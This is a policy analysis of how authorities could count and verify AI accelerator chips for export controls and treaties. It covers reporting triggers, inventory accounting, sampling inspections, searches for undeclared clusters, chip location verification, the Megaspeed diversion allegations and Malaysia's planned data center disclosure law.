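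Checking and approving a report would take companies much more staff time than sending it. If each of the 1,000 reports in the example took ten hours, the total would be 10,000 hours a year, twice what BIS estimated for its 2024 proposal. Ten hours is only an illustration, and a report that software generated from an inventory might take minutes. The authority could also learn from frequent reports, almost to the day, when a company received its chips, which the company may want to keep secret. A looser tolerance would reduce both problems. At 5%, the step would be 25,000 chips and the number of reports would fall from 1,000 to 200.

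The assumption that sites are honest is a more serious problem. Even in Cohen and colleagues' work, the attacker only chooses where new items arrive, and every site still follows the protocol. Under a change-based rule, an owner that sends no report is assumed to have a count that has barely changed, so a company could hide 100,000 chips by sending nothing. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would instead have authorities compare owners' declarations with several years of sales records and send inspectors to look for chips.

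The theory also assumes that the coordinator knows every site. Epoch AI can't name the owners of about a sixth of the world's AI computing power. If those owners didn't report, the total would fall short by about 17 times a 1% tolerance. Having the known owners report in smaller steps would not narrow that gap.

A tolerance that is harmless in a total can also hide the transfers that matter most for export controls. Suppose a cloud company sells 4,000 chips to each of five buyers. With a step of 5,000, the seller reports the loss but none of the buyers reports a gain. The missing 20,000 chips are well within the tolerance of 100,000, yet each buyer has received more than five times as many H100s as the BIS remote-access limit allows. To detect diversion, an authority would still need a report of each transfer, however small.

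### What an authority could borrow

Change-based triggers would be most useful between regular inventories. If owners file quarterly and have a month to do so, the total can be 27% too low just before new figures arrive. If they also had to give notice within five days whenever their holdings had changed by 5% since their last report, the total for those owners would be at most about 6% too low. An owner growing at the industry's rate would send about 19 notices a year, and one with a stable fleet would send none.

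A trigger would work especially well for companies that grow in jumps. CoreWeave's power capacity rose by 44% in the last quarter of 2025, and a 5% rule would have required up to seven notices in that time. In a growing industry, most unreported changes are additions, so the authority could also borrow Huang and colleagues' idea of adding the expected growth since the last report. With a 5% trigger, the addition would be roughly 2.5%.

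Cormode and colleagues mention another approach that would suit companies with long construction schedules. Each site sends the coordinator a model of what it expects to receive and reports again only if deliveries differ significantly from it. BIS's 2024 proposal already asked companies for their plans for the next six months. If those plans had included monthly chip numbers, a company would have needed to report again only when it got ahead of its plan or fell behind, as CoreWeave did when its data center was late.

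An authority could also reduce the number of reports by dividing the tolerance among owners in proportion to the square root of their turnover. Suppose one owner adds or removes 900,000 chips a year, another 100,000, and their combined error may be 10,000. With steps of 5,000 each, the larger owner files up to 180 reports a year and the smaller up to 20, or 200 in all. Steps in proportion to turnover, 9,000 and 1,000, also lead to up to 200. Steps in proportion to the square root of turnover, 7,500 and 2,500, lead to the fewest, at most 160. The saving is modest, and a single percentage for every owner would be easier to write into law.

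Full recounts are probably the most valuable idea to borrow. Felber and Ostrovsky's protocol and Cohen and colleagues' protocol both rely on them to clear earlier errors. In the computer-science model, each site recounts by reporting a single number, which it always knows exactly. A cloud company can report a number from its inventory database just as quickly, but confirming that the chips are in their racks takes much longer. An authority could therefore ask for database counts every quarter and reserve physical counts for a sample of sites.

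## Checking declared counts

An owner's declaration can list chips the owner no longer has, or leave out chips the owner does have. Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything on it is there, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA learned in Iraq that a declaration can be correct but incomplete. During the 1980s, its inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting.

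### Balancing the books

Inspectors test whether a declaration is correct with material balance accounting. The stock equation (opening stock plus receipts, minus transfers out and retirements) gives the book inventory, which is what a site should hold. Inspectors compare it with what they find:

unaccounted for = book inventory − physical count

If a cloud company's book inventory is 135,000 chips and inspectors count 134,200, then 800 are unaccounted for.

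With bulk material, such as plutonium dissolved in acid, the difference is rarely zero even when everyone is honest, because every term in the balance is a measurement with some error. A plant that separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Chips can be counted individually and leave no residue in pipes. They are more like the fuel assemblies at a nuclear reactor, which inspectors count one by one and identify by serial number. If 800 chips are missing, an investigator can look for a cause, such as a clerical mistake, an unrecorded repair or a theft.

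Serial numbers also help detect swaps. An owner could send 800 B300s abroad and replace them with 800 old H100s, and the total would still match the declared count. Checking each chip's serial number against the declared list would reveal the swap. It would also show whether an owner had moved the same chips between sites ahead of the inspectors.

Checking the chips themselves takes more work than counting racks, because they are inside servers, under cooling equipment. An inspector who counts racks and multiplies by 72 chips per rack assumes that every rack is full. US authorities have found cases in which people removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Inspectors can have servers opened, which interrupts the owner's work, or query the chips electronically, which is reliable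 only if the owner can't fake the replies.

Retirements are the hardest entries in the balance to verify. The other party can confirm a purchase or sale, but often only the owner knows whether a chip was scrapped. At the failure rates assumed earlier, a company with a million chips would write off 40,000 to 90,000 a year. If one in 20 of those entries were false, the company could move 2,000 to 4,500 chips off its books every year without creating a gap in the balance.

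Even a chip honestly written off as broken can return to circulation if someone repairs it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so they can certify the destruction themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes sending failed devices to a trusted facility. Either way, someone other than the owner would see the chip destroyed and record its serial number.

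### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine all 135,000 chips. If a share p of the declared chips is missing and they pick n chips at random from the list, then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100,000 declared chips and 1,000 missing, p is 1%. Checking 300 chips at random gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. The table shows how the required sample grows when fewer chips are missing. Its last two rows account for inspectors never drawing the same chip twice.

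| Missing from 100,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 30 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |

The required sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. For an owner with a million chips, 300 checks would still detect a 1% gap, but that gap would be 10,000 chips. Detecting a gap of 1,000 chips would take about 3,000 checks.

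Checking a few whole racks would take less time than sampling chips across the site, but it could easily miss chips removed a rack at a time. Five racks of 72 hold 360 chips, more than the 300 the formula requires. But if the owner had removed the 1,000 missing chips as 14 complete racks out of about 1,390, five racks chosen at random would include one of them only about 5% of the time. A random sample of 300 chips would be spread over about 270 racks, so inspectors would read far fewer chips than in a full count but still have to walk almost as far.

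The formula also assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves, that the owner has no time to fetch replacements and that the inspectors can recognise a fake. Even then, one missing chip doesn't prove cheating. If half a percent of an honest owner's chips were away for repair or listed at the wrong site, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 78% of the time. The list should therefore record repairs, and the owner needs a chance to explain any other missing chips before anyone raises an alarm.

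Checking a sample of chips can support a declared count only for the day of the check. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained chips from data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. After the installations had passed inspection, people allegedly took them apart and shipped the chips to China. To prevent this, inspectors would have to return at unpredictable times or leave monitoring equipment in place. Scher and Thiergart propose counting the chips once and then installing security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay in place. They think this could start immediately if governments allowed inspectors in.

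Inspectors can use the same sampling arithmetic at the factory. The paper on hardware-enabled guarantees discusses chips paired with a secure processor that could prove how the owner was using them. Because a manufacturer might tamper with some of these devices, the paper suggests testing one in every 1,000 after they are finished. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 63%.

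A sample from the owner's list can't include a chip that isn't on it. Inspectors can partly make up for this by also picking chips in the data hall and looking them up on the list. That would find undeclared chips at a declared site, but not an undeclared site.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

The appendix to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed plan for finding undeclared chips. The treaty needs a detailed plan because its threshold is only 16 H100e. Scher and colleagues rate about a dozen methods by the size of cluster each could help find. The ratings are their judgment, since nobody has tried most of the methods on chips. The table gives the ratings for countries checking on each other and adds the main gap each method leaves.

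| Method | Smallest cluster for which it is "very useful" (H100e) | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | 16 | Smuggled chips and falsified records |
| Satellite images | 10,000 | Small or disguised sites |
| Power data | 10,000 | Small sites and chips that are switched off |
| Inspections | 100 | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 | Deals that leave no trace |
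| Whistleblowers | 16 | Projects whose staff keep quiet |

**Factory and sales records.** The flexHEG paper describes a "census" of existing chips. Officials would start from chipmakers' records and any government registries, subtract destroyed chips, and compare the rest with what owners declared. Scher and colleagues would also include the sales records of smaller designers such as Cerebras and Groq. They expect that even a secret government project would have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. A foreign inspector might see only a sample of these records, which would protect most of the sellers' trade secrets.

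According to the flexHEG paper, a census should reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips. But a census that accounted for 99% of the roughly 20 million accelerators shipped by the end of 2025 would still leave 200,000 unaccounted for. Those could be thousands of forgotten servers and unrecorded write-offs, or one very large hidden cluster.

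The paper acknowledges that governments could also press companies in their own countries to falsify records, and it concludes that proving no secret government data center exists would be quite difficult in practice. It sets a more modest goal of shrinking the unexplained remainder until it is comparable to other marginal sources of computing power, such as gaming cards. That might be enough for a rule about the very largest AI models, but it would not be enough for a treaty that bans small clusters.

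Sellers can also lose track of their products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company has very little visibility beyond the computer makers it sells to, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. A census would need records from every company in the supply chain.

Scher and Thiergart still consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret data centers. The supply chain has few entry points, whereas a secret data center may be hard to detect, and a developer could spread one training run over many small sites.

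Scher and colleagues point out that commercial satellite images show the transmission lines to large data centers, which makes their electricity supply hard to hide. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would itself be visible. It could hide a data center better in a building that already has a good reason to use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure that none has been turned into a data center. For a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which needs about 1.5 megawatts for its computing equipment, inspectors would have far too many buildings to visit.

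Electricity figures are less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments may be more willing to share them, but they are easy to overinterpret. At the power per GPU that Epoch AI uses for CoreWeave, a 100-megawatt computing load could power about 68,000 H100-class GPUs or 44,000 B300s. The B300s would provide about 100,000 H100e, almost 50% more than the H100-class GPUs.

Power works better as a check on a declaration that names the chip models. Suppose an owner declares 40,000 H100s at a site where the computing equipment uses 100 megawatts at full load. The declared chips account for 59 megawatts. The other 41 could supply 28,000 more H100s or 18,000 B300s, but they could also supply ordinary servers and storage. The gap justifies a visit but does not by itself prove that the owner has undeclared chips. If the owner instead declared 100,000 H100s at the same site, they could not all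 be running, and the owner might be hiding that some have been removed.

Normal variation in the site's power use can hide small errors in the declared count. An extra 1,000 H100s would raise the site's demand by 1.5%, far less than the usual gap between a data center's capacity and its average consumption. Chips in storage use no power, so power measurements can't detect them.

**Inspections on request.** An inspector inside a building can usually tell within minutes whether it is a large data center, but getting in is difficult. The draft treaty borrows the idea of a challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. Under the draft, a country that suspected a violation would first tell the other country, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation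 didn't settle the matter, the accuser could ask the treaty's executive council to help, including by arranging an inspection.

Five days is long enough to empty a small site. A rack of 72 GB300s weighs about 3,300 pounds, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, so 1,000 chips would weigh about 23 tons and fit on two or three trucks. The owner would find it much harder to remove the power and cooling equipment, and would have to explain an empty hall with 2 megawatts of cooling. Emptying a site with 100,000 chips would mean moving more than 1,000 racks, probably in view of satellites.

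Countries may also hesitate to accuse each other. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A suspected country can also refuse to be inspected. In 1993, after intelligence suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

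**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Running a data center takes many people besides AI researchers, including cooling technicians, electricians and hardware suppliers. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters of 100 H100e or more, but only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors, who could conduct fewer of them. They rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors but only somewhat useful to the government. A government has other ways to learn what its own companies are doing, while a foreign inspector may have no other source inside a military base.

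The more people know about a hidden cluster, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 200 people knew and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87%. If each had only a 0.1% chance, it would be 18%. These illustrative figures assume that people decide independently. A government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely could make a report much less likely, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that no cluster existed.

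The draft treaty would try to encourage informants by offering them legal protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from retaliation by their own government. There are precedents for helping people with sensitive knowledge emigrate, however. A 1992 US law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with knowledge of weapons and other advanced technology.

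Governments would probably spy on each other's AI projects regardless of a treaty's terms. The flexHEG paper suggests watching for sudden changes in AI researchers' behaviour, companies that look like fronts, and industrial buildings that could conceal a data center. The draft treaty would create an office to collect such information but would not require countries to share it, because sharing it can expose an agent or a listening device. Inspectors could therefore receive a tip without the evidence behind it.

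Scher and colleagues also want governments to monitor smugglers and chip repair shops. A government could send agents posing as buyers or sellers within its own borders. This would help most with small clusters, whose owners are more likely to use the black market than to build a power station. But observed deals are only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, tallied diverted chips from trade data and six months of government records, counting only those that the documents explicitly mentioned, and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

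These methods complement each other because they fail in different ways. A site with 1,000 smuggled chips might leave no sales record and be invisible from space, but an electrician who worked there might report it. Smuggled chips at a small military site with a loyal staff could escape every method. No formula gives the number of chips that would escape, as one does for the chance that a random sample misses a gap. An authority can reasonably claim to know how correct a declaration is to within a percent, but its assessment of completeness will always involve judgment.

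### What a chip can prove about itself

Electronic identity checks could replace much of the work of walking through data centers and opening servers. A reply signed with a chip's secret key shows that that specific chip is switched on and connected, and the reply time limits how far away it can be.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated location verification on Nvidia's H100s, using an identity feature that modern GPUs already have. Shanghai is more than 3,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip through optical fiber takes at least 35 milliseconds. A reply that reaches a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds of its request cannot have come from Shanghai, but it could have come from Singapore or from the wrong building in Kuala Lumpur.

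Scher and Thiergart explain that someone who extracted the key from a chip could move the chip to Shanghai and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer in its place. They therefore consider better protection against tampering necessary. One option is the flexHEG design, in which an enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected an attack. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips. Even with these devices in use, a registry and random physical inspections would continue under the flexHEG proposal, at least until the devices had proved tamper-proof.

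The same paper suggests a way to handle chips that stop responding to checks. Each device would log when it was on and off, and the owner would have to explain the gaps. This would distinguish a chip that had spent a month in a crate from one that had missed a single check because of a network fault.

The technology in use today is much simpler. Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 and says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped outside China by late 2025. According to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking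 as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers only some of these companies. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

Fleet Intelligence doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips on its own, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The customer runs the software and shows BIS the result. If a customer had bought 10,000 chips and could show replies from only 9,000, auditors would know to ask about the other 1,000. But if the auditors' sales records listed only 9,000, they wouldn't notice that any were missing. The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check, but this kind of check can test only chips that auditors already expect to find.

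### The Megaspeed case

The allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, show what happens when the list itself is in doubt. Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba. It began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company that sold it in 2023. The US rules in force in 2025 allowed companies to rent chips outside China to Chinese customers, but prohibited sending restricted chips to China without a licence.

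The case became public in October 2025, when The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly let Chinese companies use them or re-exported them to China (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). In December, Bloomberg published figures based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), they show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing about 136,000 GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* later put the company's purchases between June 2024 and February 2026 at $4.8 billion.

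More than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centers, according to Crypto News Navigator, which carried a version of the Bloomberg report. That would leave more than 60,000 that the teams didn't see. Some may have arrived after the visits, although most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months by then.

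Nvidia told the US government that its inspections had found Megaspeed's hardware where it was supposed to be. But trade records suggested that Nvidia had undercounted by 50,000 the chips that reached Megaspeed through server makers and other partners, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Nvidia later said it had inspected additional warehouses that contained the missing hardware, but would not disclose how many chips it found there.

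Epoch AI describes the gap as the difference between the chips Megaspeed imported and those in its data centers. According to Business Today, the 50,000-chip gap is between two sets of records, and nobody has published a full physical count. The receipts in the balance were wrong. If Nvidia compared the chips on site with a book inventory that was 50,000 too low, it could have found none missing even though 50,000 were elsewhere.

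A power check would have been possible here. If half of the 136,000 GPUs were Hoppers and half were B200s, their computing equipment would need about 240 megawatts. US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. According to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*, a data center company told lenders in February 2026 that it had given another customer 68.4 megawatts once earmarked for Megaspeed. That might have been enough for about 30,000 B300s. A shortage of powered space is equally consistent with Nvidia's statement that chips were in warehouses and with chips having left the country.

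The official investigation began in 2024, according to a joint statement that the US Commerce and Justice Departments issued on 17 November 2026, which Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* summarizes. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singaporean police also carried out a check at Megaspeed. Even so, Malaysian trade records from November 2025 show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors, worth about $787 million. Chips ordered earlier or sold by other companies may have continued to arrive.

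The investigation then slowed down. In the summer of 2025, Nvidia's general counsel called the head of BIS about the case. Over the following weeks, BIS staff were told to send any request to Nvidia through the BIS head or get his approval first, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. It is unclear whether the call led to the instructions, and BIS maintains that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Late that year, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. An authority that needs a seller's records to check a buyer's count will have trouble doing so if its staff can't freely ask for them.

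Nvidia's account of its count of Megaspeed's GPUs has changed. On 29 October 2026, Huang told Bloomberg that the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one". On 1 December, he told two House committees that he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

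Two days later, at the Senate hearing, Huang described a visit to a Megaspeed site in Malaysia where Nvidia was not allowed to open certain boxes. Nvidia then suspended shipments. His account is the best public evidence that Nvidia's check of the physical stock was incomplete, because counting sealed boxes doesn't confirm what is inside them. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the claim to have counted every chip a lie (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang also acknowledged at the hearing that restricted Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. This general admission doesn't show that any of them came from Megaspeed.

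No government has publicly established that Megaspeed sent chips to China. BIS added the company to its trade blacklist on 23 November, citing a "significant risk" that it and several other companies were or might become involved in diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). The listing restricts Megaspeed's purchases but is not a finding that it broke the law. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It announced on 12 November that a US law firm would inventory all its GPUs, but it has not disclosed how many it owns (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

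A site visit can easily be mistaken for verification, as Malaysia's response to Megaspeed shows. In December 2025, Megaspeed cited on-site inspections by BIS, Nvidia and the Malaysian trade ministry as evidence that it had done nothing illegal. The ministry responded in November 2026 that it "has never cleared" the company or its Malaysian subsidiary and that its visits were part of regular monitoring, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The ministry was still working with customs officers to find out whether any of the imported chips had left Malaysia. Singapore's police were investigating the same question about servers that had passed through Singapore.

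The strongest evidence that restricted chips reached China came from serial numbers. Bloomberg found a GB300 rack listed as collateral for a roughly $14 million loan to Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company with equipment in a Shanghai data center. Reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. On 30 November, Gigabyte said the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Separately, serial numbers linked H800 servers at a Shanghai company to 22 servers that Dell had sold to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Aperia denies wrongdoing.

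Shanghai Shuoyao has described itself as a service provider to Megaspeed and called the relationship ordinary commercial cooperation. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the rack there. Public information traces the rack only as far as the customer in Malaysia, because Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who originally bought it.

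## What cloud providers cannot or will not disclose

Gigabyte presumably knows which Malaysian customer bought the rack but chose not to name the company. A colocation operator with a similar rack in a tenant's locked cage might not know it was there. A law can compel a company to hand over a record, but not one it never kept, so an authority needs to know whether a company is withholding the information or doesn't have it.

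### What each kind of provider can see

*New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips* summarizes the newspaper's reporting on a disputed case in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The newspaper reported that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center supplied by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, and that Alibaba and its customers used the chips remotely. YTL denies helping to transfer chips to Chinese customers and says it provides only space, power, cooling and connectivity.

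If the newspaper is right, YTL could measure the electricity but had no need to look inside the servers. The trade ministry describes Speedmatrix as a tenant that brought in its own servers and AI chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. Speedmatrix would therefore have known which chips it had and who its customer was. But if Alibaba rented some of the capacity to others, perhaps only Alibaba knew who they were.

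Another landlord, DayOne, rented 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. At 1,454 watts per H100 or 2,258 per B300, including each chip's share of the server's power use, that could power about 12,400 H100s or 8,000 B300s. The tenant could have left part of the space empty, so a landlord that knows only the contract can give an upper limit on the number of chips, but not the actual number.

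| Provider | Chips | Direct customer | Final user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation operator | Often knows only the power | Knows | Often doesn't know |
| Neocloud renting out its own chips | Knows | Knows | May not know if the customer resells |
| Reseller of another company's chips | Knows the capacity it rents | Knows | May not know if the customer resells |
| Hyperscaler using its own chips | Knows | Has none | Is the user itself |

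Cloud providers usually know more about their customers than colocation operators do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that cloud providers have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. A provider could probably use these to work out whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power the job has used. It can't check finer details, such as the training data, without access to the customer's code and data.

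A landlord's ignorance can also be partly a choice. The New York Times cited an analysis by the intelligence firm Infrawatch, which found systems carrying Alibaba's name connected to YTL's network in Johor. Some ran software for remotely monitoring data center equipment. If an outside firm could find those names, a landlord might have found them too, although a name on a network doesn't show who owns the chips or how many there are.

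### Why companies that know keep quiet

Customer contracts are one obstacle to disclosure. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients (*Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, so a clear reporting duty would remove much of this obstacle, but a voluntary survey would not.

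Companies also have reason to hide their counts from rivals. If a cloud company disclosed that it had paid $4.3 billion for 100,000 B300s, competitors would know it paid $43,000 per chip and could demand the same price from Nvidia. They would also know roughly how much capacity it had to sell.

Naming a customer can also be expensive. YTL Power, which owns YTL's data center business, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, within days in November 2026 as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. DayOne's planned US share listing is on hold, and people familiar with the matter say it would have to cut every link to Megaspeed to win investors back. DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, immediately after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, and told them it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix.

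Lenders and Nvidia could evidently get information about tenants that the Malaysian government was still trying to collect. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. According to another account, the cap applies only to new business. Either way, a partner has to know which of its customers are Chinese in order to comply. Lenders can withhold money, and Nvidia can withhold chips, from a company that doesn't answer, whereas Malaysia had no rule requiring companies to answer.

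### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Until November 2026, Malaysia regulated AI chips mainly when they left the country. Since July 2025, it has required permits to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through Malaysia. But importers need no licence, and data centers don't have to name their end users. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

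On 12 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. They would also have to disclose their locations and identify their operators and hyperscale customers, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 were operating.

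With import figures as well as export permits, Malaysia would have two of the terms in the stock equation. If data centers imported 20,000 chips in a year and exporters received permits for 5,000, officials could estimate that 15,000 had stayed. They would still not know how many chips had arrived before the law, how many had been scrapped and how many had left without a permit. Sales within Malaysia would make the figures for individual data centers wrong but would not change the national total.

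The power figures would be a weak check on the number of chips. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the minister had not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. He announced that operators would have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. That would discourage them from reserving more than they need, and might make reserved power a slightly better guide to what is running.

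It is also unclear who would report a tenant's chips. The plan puts the duty on data centers, but Speedmatrix imported its own chips. If the law applied only to the building's operator, the operator would need a contract requiring the tenant to disclose how many chips it had. Requiring whoever imports or owns the chips to report them would be simpler.

Later in November, Johari narrowed the plan, telling the Malaysian newspaper The Star in a written reply that data centers would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. This would reduce the paperwork and still cover the chips the US government worries about most. But the resulting count of accelerators would depend on US law. If the United States stopped controlling an older model, Malaysia's total could fall by thousands even if no chips had left the country. A literal reading of "GPU" might also exclude Google's TPUs and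 Amazon's chips.

Johari also acknowledged that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China, but said it would collect them on an ongoing basis under the new requirements. The US remote-access rule gives data centers that serve such customers only until about mid-February to get a licence. The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data center bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Some operators may have to describe their Chinese customers to the US government before any Malaysian law requires them to tell their own.

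On 18 November, Johari suggested that the United States tell Malaysia which companies intended to bring GPUs into the country, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He had seen no documents showing that data center tenants had re-exported chips. On 1 December, he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had proposed that Washington provide a list.

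The statement is hard to reconcile with the reporting on Megaspeed that used Malaysian trade records to name an importer and count its chips. Public company filings show that Speedmatrix pledged its IT equipment as collateral to a subsidiary of Alibaba. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes the problem more narrowly, as a lack of complete records identifying Nvidia's local data center customers. Most likely, several Malaysian agencies each have part of the information and nobody has combined it.

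An American list would only partly help, because BIS's reports and licences don't show every delivery and Nvidia's records may stop at the server maker. The names would also need regular checking against company registers, because ownership changes. MSFusion, one of the blacklisted companies, appeared in 2024 as a wholly owned subsidiary of Megaspeed, but by 2026 its only shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings.

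Johari wants a public registry of buyers, which could make data centers more reluctant to cooperate. Tan recommends secure, confidential reporting, so that officials can identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Customs officers could track exports just as well with a confidential register.

On 6 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim announced that he had told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the American restrictions would affect them and their workers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*. Negotiations were continuing, the disclosure law was still only a plan, and Anwar hoped for a common position among Southeast Asian countries.

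### What company accounts reveal

Publicly listed companies already have to publish accounts, but these mostly cover finances. CoreWeave is a partial exception. It advertised its 250,000 GPUs when it prepared to sell shares in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025), since a large fleet was a reason to buy them.

After the share sale, CoreWeave emphasized power instead. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 43 data centers in six countries and about 2.2 gigawatts of contracted power that is not yet active. The company gave one hint about chips in *A Defining Year for The Essential Cloud for AI*, which reports that bringing more than 260 megawatts online in a single quarter involved more than 100,000 GPUs. At 2,080 to 2,258 watts per GPU, 260 megawatts would power 115,000 to 125,000 GPUs. The company's figure is consistent with the outside estimates but too vague to replace them.

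Hyperscalers publish their total capital spending but not how much of it went on AI or on chips. Epoch AI puts the 2025 totals at about $110 billion for Microsoft, $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta. Outsiders can't work out from the accounts alone how many chips each company bought. At $43,000 per chip, Meta would have bought about 500,000 if chips made up 30% of its spending, and about 750,000 if they made up 45%.

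Leaked orders can't replace a provider's own account of how many chips it holds. Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s by August 2024, for about $15 billion. Customers later delayed or cancelled at least some of their GB200 orders because the racks overheated, so Google may not have received all of its chips.

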